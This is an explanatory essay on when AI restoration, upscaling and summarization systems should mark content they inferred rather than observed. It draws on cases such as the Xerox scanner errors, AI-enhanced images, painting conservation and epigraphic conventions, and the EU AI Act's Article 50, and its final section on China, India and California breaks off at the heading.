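# When AI systems should mark content they inferred rather than observed

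## Observed and inferred content, and how systems fill gaps

Software that restores photographs, enlarges video or summarizes documents produces a new version of a recorded source. Some of the output is observed content, which the source determines up to measurement noise. The rest is inferred content, which the system supplies from what it learned elsewhere because the source doesn't determine it. The two usually look or read alike. A mark is any signal, visible to a reader or readable only by software, that part of an output is inferred.

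Content can change without any sign even when no AI is involved. In 2013 a German construction company scanned a floor plan on a Xerox machine and got back a copy with the wrong room sizes. The rooms on the original measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three as 14.13 (Chiang, 2023, *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*). According to the computer scientist David Kriesel, in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, the error was noticed only because a room of about 22 square metres sat beside a much larger one labelled 14. The wrong digits were as crisp as the correct ones. In a cost table, a 65 had become an 85. One scanner model made the same mistakes on every scan, while another made different ones on each of three runs.

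The errors came from the compression, not from text recognition, which Kriesel had switched off. To save space, the machines cut each page into small patches, grouped the patches that looked alike, stored one patch per group and reused it across the page. If a 6 was put in a group represented by an 8, it came out as an 8. The image format, JBIG2, also allows a safer method that stores the difference between each patch and its replacement, but Xerox seems to have left out that step.

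Rick Dastin's *Update on Scanning Issue*, a series of Xerox statements from August 2013, said that the user guides and the devices themselves warned of possible character substitution in the high-compression mode. (Dastin first assured customers that the factory settings were safe, then four days later acknowledged a software bug that affected those too.) But a notice in a 300-page manual doesn't help the person who receives the scan. Chiang points out that if the copies had been blurry, everyone would have known they were inexact. The damage is also permanent because, as Kriesel notes, nobody can prove from the file which characters were on the paper where the scan shows a reused patch.

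Every digit was unambiguous on the sheet of paper, but the scanner discarded some of that information and then filled the resulting gap. Restoration software usually works from a source that has already lost the information.

### One source, many possible scenes

The standard description of restoration is a short equation:

y = F(x) + e

Here x is the scene as a perfect camera would have recorded it, F is the degradation (blur, shrinking, a scratch that hides part of the picture), e is random noise, and y is the source. Restoration means working back from y to x. The survey *Bridging Diffusion Posterior Sampling and Monte Carlo methods* (2025) calls such problems ill-posed because some information is gone and exact recovery is impossible.

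Suppose, for example, that F shrinks a picture by replacing each block of four pixels with their average, on the usual scale from 0 for black to 255 for white. Four pixels of 100 average to 100, and so do two pixels of 0 and two of 200. The first block is plain grey wall and the second is a hard edge, perhaps the stroke of a letter, but both appear in the source as 100. About 8.75 million blocks of whole-number pixel values average to exactly 100. If the noise e can shift the number by up to 2 in either direction, every block with an average from 98 to 102 also fits.

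*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "feasible set" for the realistic scenes that could have produced a given source y. The obvious way to check a restoration is to apply F to the output and see whether the result matches y to within the noise. Every scene in the feasible set passes this check, so it can catch an output that contradicts its source but cannot identify which scene in the set is the true one.

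How much the possible restorations differ depends on the source and on the detail in question. Working with satellite images sharpened from 10 metres per pixel to 2.5, Iagaru and colleagues edited buildings in good repair so that they no longer looked that way. The low-resolution image hardly changed, so no system could tell the state of those buildings from that image alone. When the team tried to delete a group of houses by the same method, the houses only blurred. They had left too strong a trace in the source to be removed, so a restoration that shows houses there is credible.

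A system can also infer that something is absent. In brain scans that recorded only a fraction of the usual measurements, the same team added a pineal cyst in a way that barely changed the measurements, and the reconstruction software returned a scan without the cyst. The software's assumptions may therefore produce a clean-looking region, just as they may produce a false lesion. The team proves that any method that gives sharp answers will make some errors of this kind.

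To choose among the scenes that fit, a system needs a prior, p(x): what it assumes is likely before it sees the source, learned from its training data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the source. In the form that *Denoising Diffusion with Progressive Posterior Sampling* (2026) uses,

p(x|y) ∝ p(y|x) p(x)

The term p(y|x) measures how well a scene x explains the source y. The result is the posterior p(x|y), the probability of each scene given the source.

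If flat grey and one particular edge are the only candidates for the earlier block that averages 100, the prior determines their relative probability, because both explain the source equally well and p(y|x) cancels. A model trained on photographs of sky might make the flat block 99 times as probable as the edge, while one trained on printed pages might make the edge four times as probable as the flat block. Posterior sampling draws several outputs that fit the source, each with the probability the model assigns it. Given the same source, the sky model would return about one edge in a hundred draws, and the page model about eighty.

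Many systems now do the drawing with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic image in small steps. Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, separate each step into two moves, following Bayes' rule:

∇ log p(x|y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y|x)

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The first term moves the picture towards what images generally look like, and the second moves it towards agreement with the source. The first term can introduce invented detail. The second can correct detail that conflicts with the source, but where F erased the information, nothing conflicts and the invented detail can stay. In one of the team's deblurring tests, a standard method put part of a pair of glasses on a face. Such methods also only approximate the second term,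 so their outputs are not exact draws from the posterior.

Android Authority ran a face through the same diffusion upscaler eight times and got eight slightly different faces, with small variations in the eyes, eyebrows, hairline and facial structure. A phone owner who sees only one of these versions has no indication that the upscaler could have produced others.

### Interpolation and generative restoration

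Upscaling produces an image with more pixels than its source, and it can be done without a learned prior. Interpolation, for example, applies a fixed formula to neighbouring pixels, such as placing a pixel with a value of 120 between pixels of 100 and 140. The image gets larger but stays blurry, so a number plate that was unreadable before interpolation is still visibly unreadable afterwards.

Generative restoration adds detail that a model learned from other images. Its results look much sharper partly because of what developers reward during training. Two black pixels (value 0) and two light ones (value 200) can be arranged in a block of four in six ways, and averaging all six gives every pixel a value of 100. A model trained to minimize squared error will therefore return flat grey when it cannot tell which arrangement is correct, and this blur roughly marks where detail is missing. A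 model trained to produce realistic pictures will instead return one of the six, with a clean edge. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on reconstruction error alone typically gives blurry results, and that the methods that replaced it often produce sharper images by inventing detail and texture.

Current phones use the whole range of methods. As Google's *How Pixel’s AI Zoom Delivers Clear Photos From Far Away* explains, plain digital zoom only crops and enlarges. Super Zoom, which works up to 30x, takes a burst of frames and uses the hand's natural movement to gather detail that a single shot would miss. Beyond 30x and up to 120x, Pro Zoom on the Pixel 11 Pro uses generative AI to rebuild the distant image with new pixels. According to Google's earlier *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action*,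 the method takes the few details available and "fills in the rest of the missing information".

Super Zoom combines several frames. A second frame, shifted by one pixel, averages a different group of four pixels, so a flat wall and a hard edge that gave the same average in the first frame will usually give different averages in the second. The extra frames therefore rule out some of the scenes that could have produced the first. Pro Zoom uses a generative model, which picks one possible scene without ruling out any others.

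Generative upscaling can alter details that the source recorded, as well as add unsupported ones. *VHA* (2026), a method for scoring hallucination in enlarged images, counts both. *FixAnything* (Vuong, Ramanan and Narasimhan, 2026) describes a similar alteration by a model that cleans up video renderings of 3D scenes, in which some frames were already good and the rest were full of artifacts. Without being told which frames to trust, the model painted over a good one, and a real wet-floor sign vanished from it and from nearby frames. The sign stayed when the model was given a yes-or-no label for each frame. These labels guide the model rather than inform viewers, but they show that a system can keep track of which content to keep and which to supply.

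### The same gap in text

A summary can restate its source, draw a conclusion from it, or add outside knowledge. For example, a committee's minutes might record that seven of its twelve members attended, that a vote needs eight, and that the budget was postponed to the next meeting. "Seven members attended" restates the minutes. "The meeting was one member short of a vote" draws a conclusion from them. In "The committee, which runs the town's libraries, met without a quorum", the clause about the libraries is outside knowledge.

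A conclusion counts as observed content if it follows from the source, even if it isn't written there. For example, a reader can work out from the minutes, by subtraction, that the meeting fell one member short. "Members stayed away to block the budget" might seem just as natural a conclusion, but the minutes don't establish the motive, and the claim could only have come from general knowledge of how committees behave. It is an unsupported statement, meaning one that the source does not establish, whether or not it is true. The remark about the libraries is also unsupported, though it may well be correct.

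Chiang describes ChatGPT as a blurry copy of the Web whose blur does not make the picture look less sharp. On this account, rewording is an acceptable kind of blur, but fabrication is not. The comparison fits a chatbot answering from memory better than it fits a summarizer, which receives the whole document and has lost nothing to compression. A summarizer fills gaps by adding details that the document does not state but that a smooth, complete account would contain. As with the Xerox copies, these additions are hard to spot, because they appear in the same typeface and the same confident grammar as the sentences around them.

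### Observed does not mean certain

Whether content was in the source is a separate question from how likely it is to be right. Both observed and inferred content can be either reliable or doubtful.

| | Nearly certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Observed** | A sharply printed 6 in a clean scan | A smudged digit that could be a 6 or an 8 |
| **Inferred** | A patch of clear sky that fills in a scratch | Letters on a number plate too distant for the lens to resolve |

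In text, too, whether content was observed or inferred is separate from how certain it is. If a letter mentions the Eiffel Tower and a system adds "France" to its summary, the system has inferred something nearly certain. If the system faithfully reports a witness's guess about the time, the guess is observed content, even though the time remains uncertain.

Keeping the questions apart matters in practice because doubts about observed and inferred content call for different responses. Someone who doubts a smudged digit can go back to the source, enlarge it, or ask whoever wrote it, but checking an inferred letter on a number plate requires another photograph, because the letter isn't visible in the original. Giving both a confidence of 80 percent would hide this difference. Observed content can also become partly inferred as software processes it. A smudge is observed as long as the output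 shows it as a smudge. If a restoration program redraws it as a crisp 8, the ink still comes from the page, but the choice of 8 over 6 comes from the program.

### The objection that every image is inferred

A photographer might reply that the top row of the table is empty. In most digital cameras, each sensor pixel sits behind a single red, green or blue filter and measures only that colour. *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (2025) points out that nobody knows how much blue light would have reached a spot that had a red filter over it. The camera works out the missing values from neighbouring pixels, often by direct interpolation, so two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary photograph are computed. The camera also removes noise and sharpens the image. In *The newest Pixels put generative AI right inside the camera*, Isaac Reynolds, the product manager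 for Google's Pixel camera, similarly describes the diffusion model as a variation on what phone cameras have done for years.

The facts behind the objection are right, and they rule out any clean line between untouched and processed pictures. But kinds of filling-in still differ, partly in how much the source constrains the result. A missing blue value can be estimated from measured blue values a pixel or so away on several sides, and a wrong estimate produces a coloured fringe along an edge. At 100x zoom, a whole face may be reconstructed from a handful of source pixels that could fit different people.

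Learned content also varies in whether it could change what the picture appears to show. Masud and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and Samsung, judge that most of what AI now invents inside cameras, such as sharper edges and texture, is benign, but they give counterexamples. In a zoomed number plate, generative upscaling turned an R into an A and an M into an N, and left an 8 that looked like a B. In a zoomed face, it changed the direction of the gaze and the shape of the mouth and teeth. A low-light enhancer made a night photograph more attractive but made its QR code unreadable.

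These two measures, how much the source constrains a detail and how much viewers conclude from it, can vary independently. The source constrains almost nothing about individual blades of grass in a distant field, but no viewer concludes anything from a single blade. A printed digit may be nearly settled by its source except for one short stroke that distinguishes a 6 from an 8. The Xerox machines had no learned content and still changed the figures on a floor plan, so "made with AI" is a poor substitute for either measure.

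If the answer is a matter of degree, someone still has to decide how much is too much, and that depends on the use. Iagaru and colleagues call hallucination a fuzzy concept and leave it to experts in each field to set the range that counts as hallucination. Skin texture added by a phone is harmless in a holiday portrait, but in a photograph meant for a dermatologist, it may be the only thing the doctor looks at.

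## Deciding when a mark is owed

The harm a filled-in detail can do depends on how it is used, so a rule for marking has to consider what people will do with an output as well as how a system made it. Filmmakers, video platforms, painting conservators, editors of ancient inscriptions and intelligence agencies have all had to decide when to mark such details, and they have reached different answers.

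### The case for marking

In January 2026 an image of a shooting in Minneapolis spread widely online. Someone had made it by running a blurry frame of bystander video through an AI enhancer. The enhancer distorted limbs, and some viewers believed that the phone in Alex Pretti's hand was a gun. In *AI Enhancement Isn’t Assistance—It’s Reconstruction, And That Changes Everything*, anlen and Cizek cite this case and others to persuade documentary makers that every pixel an enhancer adds is a prediction. Eric Yang, the chief executive of Topaz Labs, whose enhancement software many documentary makers use, told anlen and Cizek that the software synthesizes detail and does not "find" it. He also advised caution with forensic material.

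Viewers treated the Minneapolis picture as a record, and its sharpness gave them no reason to doubt it. Whoever ran the enhancer knew the picture had been enhanced, but the people who saw it in a feed did not, and most of them had never seen the video.

The Archival Producers Alliance's *Best Practices for Use of Generative AI in Documentaries* (2024), written by researchers and producers who find and verify old footage for films, extends the worry about reuse to the historical record. Synthetic material that nobody can tell from a primary source may end up in other films and teaching materials, and permanently distort that record.

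Unmarked enhancement can also discredit a genuine recording. Social media users claimed that the woman in Ghislaine Maxwell's deposition video was someone else after comparing an upscaled still from the distant, low-quality footage with other photographs of Maxwell. According to anlen and Cizek, the forensics expert Hany Farid attributed the differences to invented detail and lens distortion.

These cases show the harm more clearly than they show that marks would prevent it. A caption under the Minneapolis picture would have been lost the first time someone cropped it, so the cases support marks that survive sharing, but they give little support for other marks.

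### The case against marking everything

One objection is that most edits mislead nobody. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to disclose realistic footage that AI has generated or meaningfully altered, but it lists sharpening, upscaling, repair, beauty filters and colour adjustment as minor edits. It treats an edit as minor if it is mainly aesthetic and could not mislead viewers "about what actually happened". The Archival Producers Alliance likewise leaves retouching, restoration and upscaling out of its guidelines unless they change the meaning of the material. Some laws also exempt routine edits.

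This seems right for entertainment, where nobody needs a notice that a comedy sketch has had its shadows cleaned up. But the Minneapolis picture was also an enhancement, and it misled people about what happened. Both rules would cover it if applied with care, but a creator who finds "upscaling" on the list of minor edits may well stop reading there. A list of techniques is a poor guide because the same technique can be harmless when used on foliage and serious when used on a hand. Cizek, who sits on the advisory board for the Alliance's AI work, and anlen go further than the rules, asking for disclosure of when and how AI transforms source material, with a log of each step. Even they grant that filling in foliage is unlikely to cause serious trouble.

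A rule to mark every inferred value can't be applied literally, because even ordinary photographs contain computed colour values. They would all carry a mark, and viewers would learn nothing from it about the picture in front of them. Narrower rules can also tire viewers. If an app flags a hundred pictures and the flagged detail matters in only one, a viewer who ignores the flags will be right 99 times. YouTube now limits its prominent labels. In 2026, its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* announced that the label for photorealistic AI content would move to just below the player, or onto the picture itself in short videos. Notices about slight alterations stay in the expanded description, which viewers have to open.

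Partial marking can make the unmarked parts of a text seem more certain than they are. Suppose a summary contains ten unsupported statements and the software marks eight. A careful reader who might have checked everything in an unmarked summary may now check only those eight and trust the other two. Experiments would be needed to show how strong this effect is, but it is a reasonable concern wherever the marks are incomplete and nobody has told readers what the absence of a mark means.

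Companies have another reason to stay silent. *YouTube's AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated* (Koskie, 2025) summarizes research in which disclosing AI use consistently lowered trust in the person or organization, though by less than getting caught did. If getting caught lowers trust twice as much as disclosure, a company keeps more trust on average by staying silent whenever the chance of discovery is below one half. That chance will often be low, since viewers cannot see which parts the software supplied. This explains why companies leave marks off, but it doesn't show that viewers are better off without them, because some of the trust lost through disclosure may have been undeserved.

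Marking also takes work. The Archival Producers Alliance recommends a cue sheet listing the prompts, software version, date, timecodes and any reference material for each AI-generated element. A film crew can do this by hand for a dozen elements, but a service that processes millions of files would need software to track what it supplied. This is a reasonable requirement, because the video clean-up model FixAnything already uses a label for each frame.

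The last complaint is that marks spoil the product. Painting conservators have argued about that one for generations.

### How older crafts mark what they add

When paint has flaked off a picture, one tradition of retouching imitates the surrounding paint so closely that the repair disappears. Conservation Wiki's *Inpainting* describes this tradition as a matter of long practice and practical principles. The Italian tradition of visible retouching has an explicit theory, much of it by Cesare Brandi, who became director of the new Istituto Centrale del Restauro in Rome in 1938 (Burnett, 2010). The institute's method, tratteggio, fills a loss with fine vertical lines that blend into the surrounding colours at a normal viewing distance but are visible up close, so viewers can tell which paint is modern.

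The method works because the eye can separate lines only when the visual angle between them is large enough. A person with 20/20 sight can make out high-contrast lines that repeat every millimetre from up to about 1.7 metres away. Lines in closely matched colours merge at shorter distances. A visitor can therefore enjoy the whole picture from further back, then step forward to inspect the repair. This removes much of the reason for the complaint about spoiling the product.

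Tratteggio shows where the restorer painted but not how sure the restorer was, so a patch of sky and a conjectured finger get the same hatching. The hatching also disappears in a small reproduction, as it does at a distance, so a postcard of the painting shows no repairs.

Restorers can also leave the damage visible, which is the most honest course but sometimes detracts from the work. Earlier treatments had left many gaps showing in *Men at Arms*, a cycle that Donato Bramante painted in 1488–89 and that now hangs in Milan. In *A new aesthetic proposal for “Men at arms” by Donato Bramante*, Gatti, Canepa and colleagues judged that the gaps compromised the unity of the images, and made restoring that unity the main aim of a new treatment.

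Article 12 of the 1964 *Venice Charter* requires new parts that fill a loss in a building to suit the whole, yet be distinguishable from the old fabric, so that the repair does not "falsify the artistic or historic evidence". The International Council on Monuments and Sites adopted the charter as its founding document in 1965. *Observations on Concepts in the Venice Charter* traces ideas in the charter's preface to Brandi and the Rome institute. Article 12 covers every replacement, but it leaves open how visible the difference must be and who should be able to see it. A mason could satisfy it with a slightly different stone that most visitors would never notice. It also does not distinguish a replacement based on good evidence from one based on a guess.

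Editors of inscriptions have a finer system. Since the 1930s most have used versions of the Leiden conventions, a set of signs for recording what is on a damaged stone. In IRT2009's *Epigraphic Conventions*, the key to an online edition, plain letters are those the editor read clearly, and square brackets enclose letters that damage destroyed and the editor restored. If the editor cannot restore the letters, the brackets hold an estimate of how many characters are missing, or a question mark if the number is unknown. In [In]comparabilis, an example from EpiDoc's *Editorial restoration*, the last twelve letters survive and the editor supplied the first two.

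The signs also record whether a letter was observed separately from how certain its reading is. Editors traditionally put a dot beneath a letter that survives only in traces that would fit more than one reading. Inscriptions of Aphrodisias' *Epigraphic conventions* uses green letters on screen instead, because dots can display badly. EpiDoc, a standard for encoding such texts for computers, has one field for recording that letters are lost and another for recording that the editor has low certainty about the restoration. In print, a question mark inside the brackets shows that low certainty. Unmarked text also has a defined meaning, so readers know how to interpret it.

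The brackets don't show the evidence for a restoration, which might be a formula found on fifty other stones or the editor's hunch. Editors have also often neglected the dots, and they have disagreed about the proper status of restorations in brackets. Still, the brackets have one advantage over tratteggio, which is that they are characters in the line, so anyone who copies the whole line copies them too.

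Intelligence analysts write for people who will act on what they read. After the September 11 attacks and the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress required reviewers to check how well intelligence reports express uncertainty. Under the current version of the resulting directive, ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), analysts should separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. They should state an assumption explicitly when it is "the linchpin of an argument" or bridges a key gap in the information, and explain what follows if it is wrong.

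Lesser assumptions can go unstated, which keeps the reports readable. But the directive has no equivalent of the bracket, so the separation depends on each analyst's wording. It also distinguishes an event's likelihood from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgment, and forbids stating levels of both in one sentence. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent, but confidence levels have no such fixed definition, and the National Intelligence University reports that analysts and agencies have used the term inconsistently as a result. A mark without a fixed meaning would probably be used inconsistently too.

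### Four questions

These practices suggest a procedure that a developer or editor can apply to each part of an output.

1. **Was the part inferred?** If the source fixes it, it needs no mark. A smudged digit may still need a warning, but a different one, like the epigrapher's dot.
2. **Would a plausible alternative change someone's decision?** This is the analysts' linchpin test, applied to the other scenes or wordings that fit the source. If they would all lead people to act in the same way, the part needs no mark of its own.
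3. **Would the reader take it for recorded?** Nobody mistakes an animated reconstruction for camera footage, so its style already does the work of a mark.
4. **Is it likely to leave its context?** If so, the third question has to be asked again about the people who will see it elsewhere.

A part needs a mark if the answer to each of the first three questions is yes. If people are likely to copy the part elsewhere, the mark belongs on the part itself, so that copies include it. A general notice for the whole output suits work with many small additions that matter little individually.

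Sometimes a mark is not enough, because the missing detail is what the reader wants to find out. If two readings of a number plate fit the source equally well, a sharp image of one still steers the reader toward that number, even with a label beside it. A visible gap, like the epigrapher's empty brackets, is better. If the prior contains useful information, the system can report it as a probability without drawing it into the picture.

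The second question is the hard one because a phone maker cannot know whether a picture will be used in a family album or an insurance claim. But faces and lettering often matter and foliage rarely does, so the maker can set its defaults accordingly.

The table applies the procedure to five outputs, all of which contain some inferred content.

| Output | Could an alternative change a decision? | Would the reader take it for recorded? | Is it likely to leave its context? | Result |
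|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone night photo | Rarely | Yes | Yes | No mark |
| Film remaster | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes | General notice |
| Missing-person photograph | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly | Refusal to fill in the face |
| Medical scan | Yes | Yes, at any given spot | Seldom | Mark on the part |
| Meeting minutes | Yes, for names, votes and deadlines | Yes | Yes | Mark on the part |

The night photo and the film get similar answers, but an ordinary night photo needs no mark and the remastered film does. In the photo, the software mostly smooths noise, and the alternatives are slightly different shades of dark wall. If it redraws a shop sign or a face, the answer to the second question changes and that part needs a mark. A remaster can depart much further from its source. Netflix viewers found warped faces and gibberish lettering in an upscaled version of the 1980s sitcom *A Different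 World*. Safety isn't at stake, but a viewer may want to know that the odd faces are not in the original and that another version exists. A line in the description is enough to tell them.

People use the face in a missing-person photograph to decide whether they have seen someone. A restorer can safely repair a torn background, but if the source is too blurred to show the features clearly, a sharp invented face could send searchers after a stranger and lead a witness to dismiss the right person. The poster should show the blurred original. Age-progressed portraits of children missing for years are a harder case, because refusing to make one would leave the public with only an outdated picture. It seems better to make the portrait, with a caption inside the image marking it as inferred and the last real photograph beside it.

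A radiologist already knows that software reconstructs every scan, so a general notice would be useless. The mark should show where the measurements leave room for a different diagnosis, which the radiologist cannot see. Healthy-looking tissue may need a mark too, because reconstruction software can erase a cyst. Refusing to fill in anything would lose the benefit of a faster scan, but the clinic can take more measurements where a marked region matters to the diagnosis.

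Suppose software is writing minutes from a recording in which someone offers to send the new figures, but it cannot tell who spoke. The treasurer is a natural guess, but a wrong guess would mean the figures don't get sent. If the context makes the treasurer probable, the software can put the treasurer's name in brackets with a question mark. Otherwise it should write that the speaker is unclear. It should leave out any motive that nobody stated.

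### A recreated voice in a documentary

The director Haley Watson wanted Jaime, the subject of a film, to read from old diary entries. But Jaime had since transitioned and begun taking hormones, and their voice had changed. Watson thought an AI voice generator could recreate the earlier voice, and involved Jaime in the whole process, according to the Producers Guild of America (2025).

Jaime wrote the words in the diary, so only the sound of the voice is inferred. It is hard to name a decision that would depend on a slightly higher or lower pitch. A narrow reading of the second question would therefore excuse the film from marking the voice, but the Archival Producers Alliance would not. Its guidelines urge particular care when AI makes real people say things they did not say, and as far as the audience knows, Jaime never recorded these sentences at the time.

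The Alliance has the stronger argument, because no such recording exists, and a later filmmaker or biographer who took the voice for a period tape would be misled about the historical record. The guidelines give the similar example of turning a still photograph into a moving image, which could imply that a film camera was present when it was not. So the second question has to cover what future users might conclude about the record, as well as what today's audience might do. Jaime's consent allows the film to use the voice, but the audience would still not know that it isn't a period recording.

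The Alliance suggests captions on the material, a distinctive frame or aspect ratio, or a narrator who mentions the AI. It advises against relying only on a notice at the start or end, because people excerpt films and viewers tune in late. A narrator's remark a minute before the diary reading would also be lost if someone clipped only the reading.

### YouTube's unannounced enhancement

In the summer of 2025, people noticed that some YouTube Shorts looked different from what their creators had uploaded. PetaPixel's *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users’ Videos Without Their Consent* (2025) described sharper wrinkles in clothing, skin that looked smoother or more textured, and ears that sometimes warped. The musician Rhett Shull compared the YouTube and Instagram versions of one video and found "an oil painting effect" on the face in the YouTube version. YouTube had not told creators or viewers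 about the changes.

Rene Ritchie, who handles YouTube's relations with creators, replied that the company was using "traditional machine learning" to remove blur and noise, much as a smartphone does. "No GenAI, no upscaling", Ritchie wrote, in a statement that Digital Camera World's *YouTube admits to applying AI processing* quotes. The Atlantic's *YouTube’s Sneaky AI ‘Experiment’* (2025) answered that "generative AI" has no strict technical definition, and that diffusion models also produce sharp images by removing noise. The resemblance doesn't prove that YouTube used a diffusion model. The label hardly matters for the first question, because a warped ear that was not in the upload came from the software.

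The smartphone comparison has a different flaw. TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning* points out that a phone changes a picture before its owner first sees it, while YouTube changed videos that creators had already approved. A phone owner who dislikes the result can choose not to post it.

The answer to the second question depends on the video. For most Shorts, a smoother cheek changes nothing. But an artist called Mr. Bravo ran his videos through a VCR to get a grainy 1980s look, and the enhancement obscured it, removing observed content that was the point of the work. Shull feared that viewers would think the videos were AI-made or deepfaked and trust them less. Viewers would then be mistaking recorded footage for synthetic and blaming its creator, which is the reverse of the mistake described in the third question. A mark naming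 the platform as the source of the change would have protected both viewers and creators.

Rules that rely on creators to disclose edits would also have failed here, because Shull could not have disclosed an edit that YouTube had kept quiet about. Whoever runs the software has to mark the content, or at least tell the person who will publish it.

On August 26, 2025, Ritchie said that YouTube was working on an opt-out. Later, before introducing AI upscaling for low-resolution videos, the company promised in *5 new features to help creators shine on TV screens* to keep the original files, let creators opt out, and label the upscaled version in the settings menu, where viewers can still choose the original. People who never open that menu will not see the label. That is enough notice for an old comedy clip, but in news footage where somebody may need to identify a face, the mark should be on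 the picture.

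## What laws and developers' own rules require

Legislators wrote most marking laws with deepfakes and chatbots in mind. Restoration software is a borderline case because it adds to a real recording. Each law therefore has to distinguish routine processing from alterations that someone must disclose. The EU has published the most detailed guidance on how to do this.

### The EU's Article 50

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives providers and deployers different duties. Providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market under their own name, must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. They must also provide a way to detect the mark. Deployers, the organisations and professionals who use the system, must visibly label deep fakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed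 its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The article has applied since August 2, 2026. A late amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until December 2 to start marking, and that grace period has now expired, as Jarovsky noted that day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Fines run up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). Officials were still drafting common technical standards for the marks, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (凤凰网, 2026), so companies have to comply before all the technical details are settled.

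The marking duty has an exemption for editing. Under the legal text reproduced in *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, providers do not have to mark output to the extent that a system only helps with "standard editing" or does not substantially change its input or the input's meaning. Whether a restoration program is exempt depends on what counts as a substantial change.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) try to settle this with a test and a list. The test is whether a change affects the content's "meaning, style or intent". Standard editing prepares existing content for publication and does not generate anything new. The guidelines do not bind anyone, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but regulators will start from these examples:

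| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Sharpening and noise removal for clarity | Face replacement or "substantial facial modification" |
| Turning a black-and-white picture into colour | Changing a person's skin colour |
| Filling in pixels for clarity or to fit a new frame shape | Adding or removing people or objects, if this changes the meaning |
| Translation and transcription | Summaries, and paraphrases that change style, structure and meaning |
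| Reconstruction of medical images inside medical devices | Composite images that misrepresent people or events |

Several entries on the left are inferred content in the ordinary sense. A grey coat in an old photograph could have been green or brown, so a program that colours it adds information the photograph doesn't contain. Iagaru and colleagues showed that medical reconstruction software can erase a cyst, yet the Commission lists such reconstruction among the exempt minor edits. The list is also hard to apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, says translation and face blurring are not exempt, although the Commission's list exempts both.

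For text, the duty to mark depends on the type of document. A provider must mark an AI summary, even if every sentence in it restates the source, but doesn't have to mark a transcript, even if the software guessed at an unclear word. Very short outputs, such as single words, captions and brief strings of letters or numbers, are exempt. If a program guesses the characters on a blurred number plate, its provider would apparently not have to mark the guess when it is returned as seven typed characters, but might have to when the program draws it into the photograph.

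The European Commission treats a mixture of human and AI material as synthetic if the AI's part goes beyond standard editing, which means it must be marked. But the requirement applies to the output as a whole, so a photograph with one invented face gets the same mark as a fully AI-generated picture.

### The code of practice

Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) drew up as chairs of its working groups. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate. A company that doesn't sign it has to prove compliance some other way and can expect more questions from regulators.

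The code separates what signatories "will" do from what they are "encouraged" to do or "may" do. For images, audio, video and formatted documents, they will normally apply both signed metadata recording that the content is AI-generated or manipulated and an invisible watermark within the content. In the view of IPTC, a press technology body, only the C2PA format currently meets the metadata requirement. Plain text in a chat window can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens, the word fragments that language models work in, needs neither.

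Almost all the measures that would show a viewer which part is inferred are optional. The code encourages signatories to record what kind of operation the system performed, such as removing an object. Their detection tools may also report how much of a file the AI changed, and where. The code suggests reserving such detail for some users, since it could confuse the general public.

A text watermark illustrates the limits of the compulsory part. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark text from its Claude models to meet Article 50. If such a model summarized the committee minutes from earlier, a watermark identifying the text as the model's would cover both "seven members attended" and the invented motive for staying away, so it would not help readers find the unsupported statement.

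This is deliberate. The code describes its visible labels as information about artificial origin, not about trustworthiness. That aim makes sense against impersonation and fraud, where a viewer mostly needs to know that a machine made the video. It works badly for restoration, because someone looking at a restored photograph usually knows, or could guess, that most of it is real.

### When a viewer must see a label

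A deep fake needs more than a hidden mark. The Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Content can meet this definition even if nobody intended to deceive. Under the European Commission's reading, editing background details or reducing noise is usually too minor to create a deep fake, but substantial AI editing of the background in a news photograph may create one. An advertisement can qualify by making a product look better than it is.

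The deployer must show the label by the time a person is first exposed to the content. The code offers a free icon with the letters "AI" and, for altered recordings, the word "MODIFIED". In user tests, people noticed and understood the icon more easily when it included a clear word. Bontcheva and colleagues also encourage deployers to disclose what the AI modified, for example with text or a pictogram showing that it altered a face. For published text, deployers may label only the AI-written part. These last two provisions are optional, and they come closest to marking the inferred content itself.

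The labelling duty has two limits that matter for restored photographs. First, a deployer needs to consider only the audience it can reasonably foresee, not everyone who might later see a copy, although the code asks for repeated labels in video partly because people take clips and screenshots. Second, the Act leaves out personal use. The European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, gives the example of someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. A private person in the EU who enhanced a frame of bystander video and posted it, as happened with the Minneapolis shooting, would therefore not have to label it. The image would still carry the provider's hidden mark, unless the provider had classed the enhancement as sharpening.

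Police use is exempt from both duties only where a law explicitly authorises non-transparent use of a system to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. A detective who opens an ordinary photo app is therefore not automatically exempt. The exemption does not change the rules of evidence.

### China, India and California

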